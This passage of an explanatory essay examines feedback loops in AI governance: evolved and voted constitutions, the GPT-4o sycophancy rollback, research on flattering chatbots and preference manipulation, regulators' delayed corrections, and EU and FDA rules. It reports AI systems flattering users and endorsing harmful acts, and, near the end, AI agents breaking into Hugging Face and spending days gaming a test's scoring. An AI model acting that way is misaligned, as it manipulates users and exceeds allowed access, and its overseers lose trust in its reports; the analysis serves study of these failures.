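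Beltoft and colleagues also call Anthropic's newer constitution "illegitimate" because it justifies itself by its own arguments instead of recognised outside sources, and because it reads like internal company guidance. The criticism has some force, but the 2023 version is a poor model of legitimacy because Anthropic's staff chose which parts of the UN declaration and Apple's terms to include. Critics can argue with stated reasons more easily than with a selection of passages.

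### Rules from a search and rules from a vote

Some researchers have handed the revision of rules to software. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, placed six language-model agents on a grid of 36 squares, in two teams that had to gather materials for building projects. Every ten turns, an overseer removed the agent that had contributed least. The researchers scored each 40-turn game by

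S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C),

where P is the share of the projects completed, V the share of agents that survived and C the frequency of attacks and thefts, each between 0 and 1. Since the overseer removed four of the six agents, the best possible score was 0.6.

The search kept three populations of ten constitutions. A language model rewrote the rules in response to the scores, mostly starting from high-scoring constitutions, and the best fifth moved between populations every five rounds. After at most 30 rounds, the winning constitution scored 0.556 on average over ten games. A constitution that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt, knowing the objective, scored 0.332.

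Much of the gain came from specific instructions, such as depositing materials at once. Agents under the winning rules spent 0.9 per cent of their actions on communication, compared with 62.2 per cent under the helpful, harmless and honest rules. The winning rules' lead over the human-designed constitution is less impressive than it looks, because that constitution had only three general rules and nobody revised it after watching a game.

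*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared this kind of search with deliberation. In the deliberation games, agents began without rules, could each propose up to two amendments every ten turns, and adopted them by majority vote. Evolved rules did better than deliberated ones in a public goods game and in the grid world, where they scored 0.458 against about 0.32. Neither method clearly helped in a trading game.

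In the public goods game, each agent received ten tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by m and divided it equally among the agents. At m = 1.5, each token contributed was worth 1.5 tokens to the group, while at m = 0.75 the group lost a quarter of what it contributed. The researchers evolved the rules at m = 1.5, then used them unchanged at lower values.

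| Multiplier m | No constitution | Deliberated rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules required agents to contribute all ten tokens and to punish anyone who did not. Agents therefore had to keep contributing after this had become wasteful, and the rules went from producing the best result to producing the worst. Deliberating agents could see the current multiplier and wrote rules to suit it. A lender that fits its cut-off to boom years and does not change it in a recession makes the same mistake as the search.

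No group in the 30 deliberation games proposed that agents pay to punish free-riders. Niranjani and colleagues think self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. They may be right, but one deliberated rule they cite is a 5 per cent penalty for contributing too little, which is a kind of sanction. The search also had an advantage unrelated to who wrote the rules, because it could test many constitutions in complete games, while each deliberating group had a few votes within one game. All the agents used the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B, and a different model might have readily proposed punishment.

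Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the methods by evolving a first set of rules and letting agents amend it. That seems sensible, though they have not yet tested it.

### Living constitutions

People affected by a model may want different things, and a single score cannot capture those differences. Beltoft and colleagues propose a "living constitution" for publicly sponsored national models, with Denmark as their example. Citizens would suggest and challenge provisions, and a joint committee of developers and citizens would decide on them.

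Each provision would be classed as settled, contested or underdetermined. It is settled if the committee broadly agrees. It is contested if a recognisable group still disagrees about values after informed discussion. The document then includes the minority's wording alongside the majority's, much as courts publish dissenting opinions, so anyone can see if the same group loses in version after version. A provision is underdetermined if the committee deliberately leaves the decision to each place where people use the model, for example because national laws conflict.

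Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50 for 100 rounds to test whether hostile citizens could take over the process. Developers held half the seats and always acted in good faith, while randomly selected citizens held the rest. Each provision was either harmful or harmless. Honest members identified it correctly 85 per cent of the time, and hostile members voted for harmful provisions 95 per cent of the time. A run passed if at least 90 per cent of the adopted provisions were harmless.

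At least 95 per cent of runs passed when up to 55 per cent of citizens were hostile and tried to insert harmful provisions. This limit was 80 per cent when the hostile citizens instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, and 65 per cent when they mixed the two tactics. The headline result is that the process withstands 50 per cent bad actors among citizens if people acting in good faith hold 75 per cent of committee seats. Those two percentages describe the same situation, because when half the citizens are hostile, they fill about half of the citizens' 25 seats, or a quarter of the committee.

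Simple arithmetic explains most of this result. With k hostile members, a harmful provision receives on average

0.15 × (50 − k) + 0.95k = 7.5 + 0.8k

votes, and it needs 25. A quarter of the committee is 12 or 13 members, which gives about 17 or 18 votes, so harmful provisions rarely pass. When developers held 75 per cent of the seats, the process withstood even an entirely hostile population, because the citizens could again fill only 12 or 13 seats. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this protection reduces citizens' power.

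The result depends heavily on the assumed accuracy of honest members. If they recognised harm only 70 per cent of the time, a harmful provision would get about 23 votes on average under the same formula, and roughly a third of such provisions would pass by chance. The simulation also assumes that honest members make their mistakes independently and that developers never try to take control. It gives every provision a true label, whereas people arguing about a real constitution often disagree about what counts as harmful.

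A simulation of this kind is better at exposing weak points than at showing that a process is safe. One weak point is the committee's capacity. It could handle 20 items a round, but citizens submitted 20 proposals a round in addition to their challenges. Even with no hostile citizens, an average of 465 items were waiting at the end, and only 77 per cent of harmless proposals had been added to the document. Another is that averages hide failures. When 60 per cent of citizens were hostile and tried to insert harmful provisions, 98 per cent of adopted provisions were harmless in the median run, yet more than a quarter of runs failed.

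### Governments that draft with AI

Governments have begun to use AI to write and review their own rules. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The government said AI would connect laws with court rulings and public services, track the effects of legislation and suggest amendments, and that this could make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster.

In the United States, *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency had built an AI tool to find federal regulations that the law no longer required, aiming to eliminate half of all federal regulations. The housing department had used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks. In January 2026, *ProPublica* reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model.

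The American uses don't necessarily create a feedback loop, since a tool can draft or review a text without receiving any data on its effects. The Emirati plan creates one deliberately. If it works, a harmful law could be amended in months instead of years. But court rulings cover only disputes that went to court, and service records cover only people who applied. A law that discourages people from claiming a benefit could therefore look successful on both measures, much as a strict cut-off can look successful to a lender. None of these announcements shows whether the resulting rules are better, and faster drafting is not evidence that they are.

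### When one model writes, applies and grades

A more serious problem arises if the same model drafts a rule, applies it and grades compliance. If the model takes the railway's phrase "as soon as reasonably possible" to mean 60 days, it may refuse a claim made on day 70 and then grade the refusal as correct. Measured compliance would be perfect even if every passenger and manager thought 90 days was reasonable.

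Constitutional AI, the method used to train Claude, already combines two of these roles. As Beltoft and colleagues describe it, a model revises responses to fit the constitution, and AI feedback then replaces human preferences between responses. Claude models also contributed to the constitution, but people led the writing, so the feedback loop is only partial.

How much independent graders help to break the circle depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the model. If a model misapplies a rule in 10 per cent of cases and a separate grader misses a fifth of those errors, errors remain in 2 per cent of cases. If the grader shares the model's misreading in half of the misapplied cases and misses a fifth of the rest, errors remain in 6 per cent. Graders from different companies may still share misreadings, because they were trained on much of the same text. Agreement between graders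 also doesn't show that they are right, as Han and Kim's experiment with rewritten criteria illustrated.

An outside measurement can be a better check on a rule than a second opinion. In the grid-world experiment, GPT-OSS-120B both rewrote the rules and played the agents, but the score came from counting materials, survivors and attacks. A badly worded rule therefore led to a low score even if the model rated it highly. As the public goods game shows, however, a rule can pass every measurement under one set of conditions and fail when they change. Many written rules also deal with things that can't be counted, such as whether a refund was fair.

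The other common reply is to use precedents. If people decide that the hospital patient should get a refund, the railway can require every later version of its rule and its model to give the same answer. This fixes some answers before the model interprets the text. The model still has to judge which new claims resemble the old one. Precedents that come only from appeals will also reflect the passengers who complain. The railway could instead draw refused claims at random and have people decide them without seeing the model's answer. That sample would still leave out passengers who read "28 days" and never claimed.

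## How model outputs change the goals a system pursues

A railway may want its refund decisions to be fair, but it cannot measure fairness directly, so it has to train its claims model on an objective it can measure, such as the share of passengers who give the reply a thumbs-up. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on chatbots and mental health, calls the gap between such a measure and the real goal a source of "proxy failure". Its two older examples are citation counts as a proxy for a scholar's contribution and GDP as a proxy for a society's wellbeing. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

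A model's outputs can change the goals a system pursues without a feedback loop. A loop forms if the outputs also change what people want or approve of, and the next model is then trained on their approval.

### How optimisation widens the gap

Suppose a passenger's approval of a reply is the sum of its quality and its flattery, which vary independently and by the same amount. If the railway picks the reply with the highest approval out of ten, its approval will be about 2.2 units above average and its quality only 1.1, where a unit is one standard deviation of quality. If the railway picks from 1,000 replies, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Stricter selection gives passengers better replies but roughly doubles the gap between approval and quality. If flattery varies more than quality, and more flattering replies tend to be lower in quality, stricter selection can make replies worse.

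Even when a system pursues the right objective, measurement error can make its measured performance diverge from its actual performance. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that propose changes to themselves, test them and keep whichever scores best. Suppose every proposed change lowers performance by half a point, and the test has a typical error of one point. A developer who tries one change per round and keeps it if it appears to help will accept 31 per cent of the changes. With ten changes to choose from, at least one will appear to help in about 97 per cent of rounds, so performance falls by almost half a point per round on average, even though every accepted change shows a gain. Using sixteen times as many test questions reduces that 97 per cent to 21 per cent.

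This calculation assumes new test questions in each round, but developers commonly reuse the same ones. According to the paper, this may make the system more conservative, because a version that once scored well by luck is harder to beat. The developer may then keep that version instead of a better one.

### When approval changes

A chatbot company has two possible answers to a common question. Answer A scores 8 for quality and 6 for approval. Answer B is more flattering and scores 6 for quality and 9 for approval. The company trains its model on a reward equal to quality plus w times approval, so A earns 8 + 6w and B earns 6 + 9w. B earns the higher reward only if w exceeds 2/3.

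The company sets w at 0.5, and A wins. People then get used to answers like B, perhaps through a trial or a rival's chatbot, and their approval of B rises to 11. B now scores 6 + 11w, so it wins whenever w exceeds 0.4.

| At w = 0.5 | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward before people get used to B | 11 | 10.5 |
| Reward afterwards | 11 | 11.5 |

The next model will give answer B even though nobody changed the reward formula. The company will record an improvement from 11 to 11.5, although quality has fallen from 8 to 6.

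When w is between 0.4 and 2/3, the winner depends on what people have already seen, much as the university's admission rule depended on where it started. This makes the change hard to reverse. If the company raises w to 0.7, B wins and people get used to it. Returning w to 0.5 will not bring A back until people's tastes change again.

Approval may have risen because people discovered that B is useful in a way the quality score misses, in which case the score needs correcting. It may also have risen because people increasingly like flattery. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

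Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains real chatbots on people's approval. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people tend to favour information that supports their existing beliefs, so a model can learn to validate users because validation feels good to them at the time.

Written comments are also an unreliable guide. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) had a stronger model rewrite chatbot answers, either from scratch or by following the user's comments. In conversations with negative feedback, an automatic grader preferred the version that followed the comments in 44 per cent of cases when the grader could see the comments, and in 9 per cent when it could not. Because the grader is also a model, these results show that comments do not reliably improve an answer's score, but are weaker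 evidence about whether they helped the user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, 500 million people a week used OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of its main models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily.

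OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the example above, this amounts to raising w. OpenAI's account does not give the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was.

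Before release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

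The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks that had trained the model. A larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The written goal in the Model Spec gave no protection either, because it stayed the same while the training reward moved away from it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

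OpenAI then changed its release procedure. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It began adding sycophancy tests, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some users. It had said little about this update beforehand, and said it would announce even subtle ones in the future.

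A few days earlier, a shorter note from OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This new objective should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but a user's satisfaction after a year also reflects how using the model has changed them.

The episode is good evidence that user approval can push a model away from its developer's stated goal. It does not show the other half of the loop, in which the model changes what users like, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days and did not report whether this had happened.

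### What flattery does to the people who receive it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models endorse users' actions and how this affects people. They first gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's consensus was that the writer was wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them on average. When given statements about harmful actions, including deceit and forgery, the models endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time.

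The paper reports that, across all the prompts, models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared answers that affirmed the user with answers that disapproved. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of the affirming answers on seven-point scales.

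| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the affirming adviser more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of those who had read affirming answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. A warmer tone made no difference to how far the answers changed people's judgement. People trusted the adviser less when told it was AI rather than human, but its answers changed their judgement just as much, so a label saying "AI" is unlikely to protect users.

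The experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as approval. Some of the effect could therefore come from disapproving answers making people more contrite, not from flattery making them less so. All the participants were in the United States, and "dependence" was measured as a stated intention to return, which may not match what people later do.

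These results support the starting point of the example of answers A and B, where people approve more of the flattering answer. The results do not test the rise from 9 to 11, because each participant had only one interaction. Glickman and Sharot's experiments with faces showed that a biased system can shift people's judgement, but they did not show that people come to like biased answers more.

Evidence about longer use is weaker. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week trial with 981 people. Those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions linked to chatbots, reports that conversations tend to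 continue longer when the chatbot endorses a user's delusion, but this is also a correlation.

Dohnány and colleagues simulated conversations between a worried employee and a chatbot, using a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini for each role. Over 300 ten-turn conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation shows that a chatbot can adapt to a user's fears in an unhelpful way, but it's doubtful that a language model responds as a frightened person would.

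### Which version of a person's wishes should count

If using a system changes people's preferences, a developer who aims to give them what they want has to decide which preferences to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls such preferences influenceable. In one of its examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food, so the assistant cannot satisfy both requests.

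In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He values the first one he sees at −100, but it converts him, and he values each later one at +100. A system that maximises his total satisfaction, measured by his values at each moment, breaks even after two steps and gains from the third, so its best strategy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him.

Using Bob's original wishes avoids this outcome, but the same rule goes wrong in an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

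Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose wishes should count, and find a flaw in each.

| Wishes that count | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing people to make them easier to please, as with Bob |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in a single step |
| Those the person had at the start | Can prevent a change of mind, or make someone like Derek miserable |
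| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Those of each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Those of the present step only | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward clickbait |
| One version that the designer considers correct | Requires someone to choose it, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
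| Every version, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Ordinary training from human feedback resembles the second answer. Raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

The company with answers A and B might choose the third and keep using the ratings people gave before they knew B, which would keep A ahead at w = 0.5. But a company that retrains regularly collects new ratings each time, and people who have grown used to B will report that they like it. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose preferences after conversion would confirm themselves at the next retraining. Early ratings are also limited because people preferred the flattering answer from the start. Using those ratings prevents the loop from strengthening that preference but does not remove it,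 so the company still needs a separate measure of quality.

Changing the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the system counts its rewards, does not solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out slow forms of influence, but it also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks at first but loses trust over time, and avoiding it was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A long horizon counts those harms, but it also gives a strategy like converting Bob time to work. OpenAI's shift to long-term satisfaction involves the same trade-off.

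These examples are invented, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows people's preferences and how they change. They reply, convincingly, that real designers know less and so face a harder problem. A deeper objection is that people welcome much of the influence on them. A pupil who hates mathematics and learns to love it could be described with the same numbers as Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that a different story can make the same influence look desirable, and conclude that designers must either risk doing too little or judge which kinds of influence are legitimate. That seems right, but a company that earns more when people use its product more has a financial interest in that judgment.

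The last answer in the table is too strict as a general rule, but it could work as a warning. If B beats A on new ratings but loses on the early ones, as it does at w = 0.5, someone should examine the change before the company trains on it.

### The lock-in hypothesis

The same loop may affect what a whole population believes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn them again from people who have become more confident. It defines "lock-in" as a state in which some ideas persistently dominate and the alternatives fade or disappear. If the dominant belief is false, new evidence may no longer change people's minds.

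In one mathematical model, an AI system and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same number. Each person makes noisy measurements of it. The AI combines everyone's beliefs, giving each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person then gives the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence even though it contains their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice.

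Each round trip multiplies this recycled confidence by the loop's gain, (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If the gain is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. If the gain is 1 or less, members' private estimates and the real evidence prevail. With 100 people, weights above 0.1 are enough for lock-in.

Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but they add in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the weight the AI gives each person shrinks in proportion to the number of people, the gain does not depend on population size, and a system with millions of users could stay well below the threshold.

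They also simulated 100 people with copies of GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model, which summarised the agents' own opinions. On four topics from a Reddit debating forum, opinions converged near one end of a 0-to-1 scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. The agents were told how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence during the simulation. Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment suggested that language models may also follow a crowd more readily than people do.

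The most direct evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. If new models recycle users' beliefs, this variety should start to fall faster when a newly trained version replaces an old one.

On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three version changes that could be studied. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Overall, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

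A new version differs from the old one in more than its newer human data. It may attract different users or suit different tasks, and either could change what people write about. Qiu and colleagues say they do not yet know why the drops occurred. People may also hold as many beliefs as before even if their messages to a chatbot contain fewer concepts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Copilot had different kinds of users, and warned that results from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user.

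Other forces work against lock-in, including fact-checking and training on sources independent of human opinion. Research on echo chambers in recommender systems has also produced conflicting results, despite its much longer history. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is preliminary, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest randomised experiments, which chatbot companies are in the best position to run.

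### Targets that follow the measurements

An organisation can also change its goals while its users' preferences stay the same, because some effects are much easier to measure than others. Suppose the chatbot company cares equally about approval and wellbeing. For each proposed update, it compares the share of users who approve in two groups of 10,000. It also surveys 200 people in each group and compares the share who say they are doing well. If both shares are near 50 per cent, the company can detect a difference in approval of about 1.4 percentage points or more, but a difference in reported wellbeing must be about 10 points or more to be detected.

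An update that raises approval by two points and lowers wellbeing by five will usually show a clear gain and no detectable loss. If the company accepts four such updates and compares each only with the previous version, wellbeing falls by 20 points. Its stated goals still give both measures equal weight, but every decision has depended on approval alone. Comparing the latest version with the first would probably reveal the loss, provided the company still had the first version and a record of what it was trying to achieve.

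The GPT-4o release followed a similar pattern on a small scale. OpenAI had clear measurements of what users liked and only a few testers' impressions that something was wrong, and it relied on the measurements. It is hard to know how often this happens elsewhere, because companies rarely publish accounts of decisions they regret.

The convenient measure may become the official target over several years. The lender's bonuses for low default rates could arise this way, because it is easier to forecast whether a borrower will default within a year than how a loan will affect the borrower's life over ten years. Staff then have a reason to defend the measure, and the next model will learn from loans they chose with the bonus in mind.

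Some changes of goal are improvements, however. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it would make this use a larger part of its safety work. The company had learned from how people used its product that it had a responsibility it had not planned for. Unlike the lender's drift towards default rates, this change added a goal that is difficult to measure, and OpenAI announced it publicly.

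## How companies and regulators respond, and what delay does

OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update four days after starting the release, and then changed its release tests. Regulators follow a similar loop over months or years. Someone observes harmful behaviour and reports it, an authority assesses it and changes a requirement, and developers adapt their systems, which then behave in new ways. Governments intend this to be a balancing loop, but a correction based on old evidence can increase the error it was meant to remove.

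### Correcting last year's error

Suppose a regulator reviews a benefits office once a year, and the office investigates 10 more claims in every 1,000 than it should. If each review removes k times the current error, it multiplies the error by 1 − k. At k = 0.5, the error halves every year. At k = 1.2, the regulator overcorrects, and the error goes from 10 to −2, 0.4 and −0.08 in successive years, where a negative number means too few investigations. The error shrinks toward zero for any k between 0 and 2.

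Now suppose the regulator has only the previous year's figures. If e(t) is the error in year t, then

e(t + 1) = e(t) − k · e(t − 1).

If the error is 10 in each of the first two years and k is still 1.2, the errors in the next five years are −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1. The first review cuts 12 investigations per 1,000, which leaves the office two below target. At the next review, the regulator reads a report that still shows ten too many and orders another cut of 12. The swings grow by about 10 per cent a year. They shrink only if k is below 1, and that limit falls to about 0.62 if the figures are two years old and 0.35 if they are four years old.

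Gentle correction leaves a larger lasting error when conditions keep changing. If new technology adds two points of error every year, the error settles at 2/k, which is 4 points at k = 0.5 and 8 points at k = 0.25. A regulator with four-year-old figures has to keep k below 0.35, so under this rule it cannot hold the error much below six points.

The regulator could do better by taking into account the orders it has already given. Last year's report showed ten too many, and the regulator has since ordered a cut of 12, so the office is probably two short. This estimate is right only if the office obeyed and nothing else changed. Most regulators can't express an error as a single number, but they can find out how old their evidence is and which of their corrections it leaves out.

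### The EU's clause on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets some of its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used for credit, public benefits, hiring and policing. Article 15 explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any such loops that remain.

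The Article 15 clause on systems that "continue to learn" describes a patrol algorithm that updates itself on the crimes its own patrols find. It is less clear whether the clause covers a lender that replaces its model once a year. The lender could argue that each version is fixed and so does not "continue to learn", although the loop is the same as if the model updated itself every night. A model that never changes can also be part of a closed loop, as when a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score. Another part of Article 15 requires resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people, which might cover both cases. The clause's wording fits changes to categories, cut-offs and goals less well, because these are not outputs that become inputs.

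*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A hospital's new X-ray machine can also cause such a shift. Grouping the two helps with testing, but they need different remedies. Retraining on the new images corrects for the new machine, but in a feedback loop the retrained model changes the data again.

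Article 72 also requires the provider, usually the developer, to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system throughout its lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 15. According to a recital reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, this monitoring should help to address sooner the risks of systems that keep learning.

Organisations that use a system have their own duties under Article 26, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also keep its automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, with a minimum of six months. A benefits office that retrains once a year could therefore delete logs before the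 feedback loop had completed one cycle, unless someone decided that the system's purpose required keeping them longer. Both articles also exclude sensitive operational data held by police forces. Monitoring may therefore be weakest for predictive policing, where researchers have studied feedback loops most closely.

Most of these rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's general start date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

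| Rule | Date as it now stands |
|---|---|
| Commission guidance and template for monitoring plans | 2 September 2027 |
| High-risk requirements, including Article 15, for listed uses such as credit, benefits and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| The same requirements for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

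The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72, which is in a different chapter. But that article requires companies to monitor compliance with rules that do not apply yet, so it probably has little practical effect for now.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems that companies put on the market before the requirements start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to avoid changing old designs, even those that need repair. Meanwhile, a system that learns from its own decisions could drift far without anyone redesigning it. The amended article doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a design change, which will matter a great deal to lenders.

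### Approving changes before they happen

Medical regulators face the same problem more acutely. If every retrained version of a diagnostic model needs a new application, hospitals may use an outdated version for months. The US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how the agency can approve some changes in advance. According to Vecchione's summary, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer's plan should describe the intended modifications, assess their impact, and explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them.

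Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new marketing application. The guidance also sets out when a change still needs one. This lets a manufacturer correct errors sooner, but the correction may still be wrong, because the company and the regulator have to choose the acceptance tests before they see how the device affects patients.

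A plan that allowed any retrained version with good discrimination and calibration would approve the harmful radiotherapy model from the cancer example after retraining. A better plan would also compare the survival of patients whose doctors used the model with that of similar patients whose doctors did not. FDA guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities, according to the agency's standard reminder, quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens, so this comparison would depend on what manufacturers propose and what FDA reviewers insist on.

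### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Other laws require developers to report problems to authorities quickly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for widespread harm to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

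A reporting deadline shortens only the time between a developer noticing an incident and reporting it. An authority still has to understand the incident and decide what to do. Reporting also suits sudden events better than slow loops. An error in a lender's records that takes 22 years to approach its full size doesn't become an incident on any particular day. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover discrimination by such a lender, but someone would have to recognise the discrimination first.

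Incident reports also have selective labels. A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that hardly monitors them. If a regulator sends its inspectors wherever it has the most reports, it will repeat the mistake of the patrol algorithm and give companies a reason to monitor less. The regulator needs to know how much monitoring was behind each report.

### From a break-in to a lawsuit

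In July 2026, AI agents (language models that can take actions on a computer) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. The responses show how the stages of governance fit together, and how easily readers can infer causes from a list of dates when the evidence does not establish them.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents' goal was to steal solutions to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate how the most serious ones arose from training and deployment. It wanted independent researchers to conduct or at least review those investigations.

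Such an investigation soon followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, focusing on the week from 7 to 13 July. In a post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

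METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. A developer can respond to theft by guarding the answers better, but if agents want to satisfy the scoring system by any available means, the developer also has to reconsider what its tests and training reward. The report came out about six weeks after the break-in, and the better diagnosis was probably worth the wait, provided that OpenAI contained the agents in the meantime.

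Several other responses followed.

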